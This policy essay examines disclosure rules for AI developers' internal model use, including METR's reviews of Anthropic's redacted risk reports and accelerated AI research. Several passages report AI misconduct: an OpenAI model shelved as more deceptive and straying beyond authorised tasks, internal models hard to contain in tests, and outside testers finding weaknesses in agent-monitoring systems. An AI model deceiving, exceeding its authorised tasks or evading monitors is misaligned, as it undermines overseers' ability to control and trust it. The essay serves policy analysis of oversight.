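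Charnock and colleagues point out that the law also requires a developer's published safety framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides to use a model extensively inside the company. The public can therefore read the promised procedure in advance, but not the result for any particular model.

The summaries are confidential, so officials may learn of a risk months before the public does. Officials can ask the developer questions but, as with incident reports, can't order it to change anything. New York's law will also require confidential quarterly summaries.

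### Four kinds of information

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what developers should disclose about internal models. Charnock and colleagues propose four categories of information, and for each, they weigh the benefits to outsiders against the possible drawbacks of disclosure.

| Category | Example of what to disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones | Outsiders can spot sudden advances | Rivals learn about research strategy and may speed up |
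| Usage | Which tasks the models do, and for how long without human direction | Outsiders can judge how serious an accident could be | Rivals learn about working methods; regulators may object |
| Safety mitigations | How the developer monitors the models and tests that monitoring | Experts can look for weaknesses | Attackers, or the models themselves, may learn how to evade the controls |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, and who has access | Outsiders can find gaps in the company's procedures | The company may avoid looking for problems it would have to disclose |

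Under one proposal, developers would publish a general summary for most risks and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted testers. They would report whenever their internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The requirement to report significant changes is more valuable than the 90-day deadline, because a model can go into wide use the day after a quarterly report. But the developer decides which changes are significant, and it may be tempted to count few of them.

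They also list four disclosures as a starting point for companies that won't accept the whole set. One is the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. That figure would reveal little about a company's methods, and outsiders could see from a sharp fall that people were checking less of the work that shapes the next model.

Outside testers have already found problems in internal safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In a similar exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this. The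 testers could not stop anything, but they had access while the systems were in use and knew what to look for.

Charnock and colleagues concede that written reports on internal models are harder to verify than claims about a public model, because outsiders can't test internal models. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a regulator could later compare the written record with the facts. METR has since made a similar comparison at Anthropic.

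### The public and private versions of one report

Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports that aren't tied to model releases. One section covers whether AI is speeding up AI research enough that it could lead to catastrophe. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic judged this risk to be very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

METR (2026) published a review of that section on 8 May. METR found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion anyway, because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release supported it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the published report. The review therefore seems to have improved the document, but it came too late to influence the release of Opus 4.6.

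Anthropic's second report, published on 14 August, covered February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from the following day, says the report is 186 pages long and that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an outside review but had not.

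METR read both the public version and a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using one of the private indicators, METR calculated a factor of 1.97.

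The public wording implied a confidence that the factor was below two, which the company did not have, though the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement. Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Such a warning is much less useful to outsiders when it reaches them almost four months later.

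### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published that review on 5 November together with a larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

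METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of analysing the test scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4 times.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. For a doubling, that would mean AI alone raised the pace by a factor of roughly 1.8, close to Anthropic's private estimate. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers at the company saw signs that this might soon change.

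If the pace of AI progress has doubled, a 90-day interval between reports now covers about as much change as 180 days did before. A quarterly summary that once gave officials a reasonably current picture may now describe models that the developer has already replaced.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety work and improving its models. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions might affect METR's future access to companies.

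Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including forecasts and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

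Readers therefore have METR's conclusion and its word that the hidden evidence supports it. This is much better than having only the company's word, especially since METR criticised the company in public. But outsiders can't check the central estimate, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

### What anyone could change by November

The table counts from 15 July, the date of the models that METR reviewed.

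| Date in 2026 | Days after 15 July | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | 30 | Anthropic publishes its risk report |
| 12 September | 59 | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower progress across the industry |
| 5 November | 113 | METR publishes its two reports |
| 10 November | 118 | Anthropic states that it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress |
| 19 November | 127 | Anthropic's shares start trading |
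| 30 November | 138 | Amodei announces a delay in training the next model |
| 4 December | 142 | Anthropic declines to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted METR report |

By November the July models had already done research that nobody could undo, but outsiders could still influence how Anthropic used its next models. Investors also still had to decide whether to buy shares, and they received METR's findings 14 days before trading began. Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met its own threshold. It based this judgment on its overall pace and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

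The disclosures do not seem to have put investors off. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the initial public offering raised $81 billion, the most on record. A finding that worries a safety regulator may attract shareholders, because faster progress can also mean higher profits.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and technology committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. The company's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused a week later because the missing material was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the evidence,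 but not a reason to withhold it from a committee.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for new laws and described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it was also moving more than 100 technical employees to projects including alignment.

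METR's findings may have contributed, but Amodei had been arguing for a slowdown since September. His first reason, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He said in November that the delay was not a response to any specific incident. Anthropic made the decision without outsiders, who learned of it afterward.

A member of the British Parliament asked the government about Anthropic's decision to "pause the release" of its next model, but the company had actually postponed training it. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the Foreign Office answered that the AI Security Institute continued to test the most capable models before their deployment. It did not specify whether "deployment" included companies' own use of the models.

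### A 14-day wait inside the company

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports both this promise and the training delay.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He imagines that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, so waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days. This objection is strong if the wait is meant to slow progress. Amodei described the wait as an experiment and a "first small step", so the company may lengthen it.

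The wait could be more useful if it were used for a review, but Anthropic has not promised to tell regulators when each wait starts. A 21-day review would also end a week after the research began, even if the overseer received the model on the first day.

Evaluators who already work inside the company could start sooner. Amodei supports giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and Anthropic has begun working with some. In his September essay, he conceded that in the company's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Embedded evaluators would reduce that control. But if the company can still redact their findings, they may know about a danger in August and still be unable to explain it to outsiders in November.

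### Models that never reach the public

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it. The company had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

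OpenAI's decision not to release the model was cautious, and it released a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Late disclosure did less harm than it would have after a release, because the public did not need to prepare for a model it could not use. But a company can shelve a release and keep using the model internally. The state laws do not require a developer to tell the public anything about a model it finds too deceptive to release, though they require a published report on even a fairly safe model if it is released. California's confidential summary might cover the unreleased model if the developer used it internally and assessed the risk.

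Other developers would also benefit from knowing what went wrong. If a training method made GPT-6.1 Astra more deceptive, a competitor using a similar method could check its own models. OpenAI has good commercial reasons not to publish the method, but it could share a warning in confidence.

The problem may extend well beyond one model. On 24 November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

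OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic's point matters more for disclosure rules because, if developers come to keep their strongest models internal, a deadline tied to public release will apply mainly to weaker models.

The Axios account describes staff opinion, and outsiders have no test results to check it against. Companies can allow such checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for its first report on risks from internal AI agents. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report.

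### Whether to require earlier disclosure

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. According to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the framework would give the federal government a closer view of that work. It addresses a gap, because the most important facts about a model's internal use can be months old by the time the model is released.

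The most obvious objection to disclosure is that it could expose trade secrets. Figures on how a company divides its computing could reveal its research strategy, and news of a training run could alert rivals to a product long before its launch. This is a good reason to limit what developers publish, but a weaker one for withholding information from a regulator. Even so, every additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

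Charnock and colleagues distinguish methods for shaping a model's behaviour, which developers can usually describe safely, from the specific controls that catch violations. A detailed account of those controls could help an attacker, and a misaligned model might learn from it. Developers could therefore publish how often they test their monitoring and whether the tests succeeded, but give the technical details only to approved testers.

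The effect on rivals is harder to manage, because disclosure could speed them up in two ways. They might copy a useful technique, which redaction can prevent. They might also see that a competitor is moving quickly and take fewer precautions. Redaction did little to prevent this second effect in METR's case, because METR published the doubling, which was the finding most likely to alarm rivals. Hiding that figure would also have kept the warning from legislators.

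A short delay before publication would answer part of the objection. When extensive internal use begins, a developer could inform a regulator that has the power to act, then publish a summary 90 days later. The public would still find out late, but the delay need not be long, because technical secrets probably lose their value sooner when progress is fast.

Without that power, the regulator would be in the same position as California's emergency office. Amodei's own proposals go beyond disclosure to include mandatory testing and rules to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Legislators who adopted such rules would need to decide whether "deployment" includes a company's own use. If it doesn't, a developer could keep using a model blocked from deployment to develop its successor.
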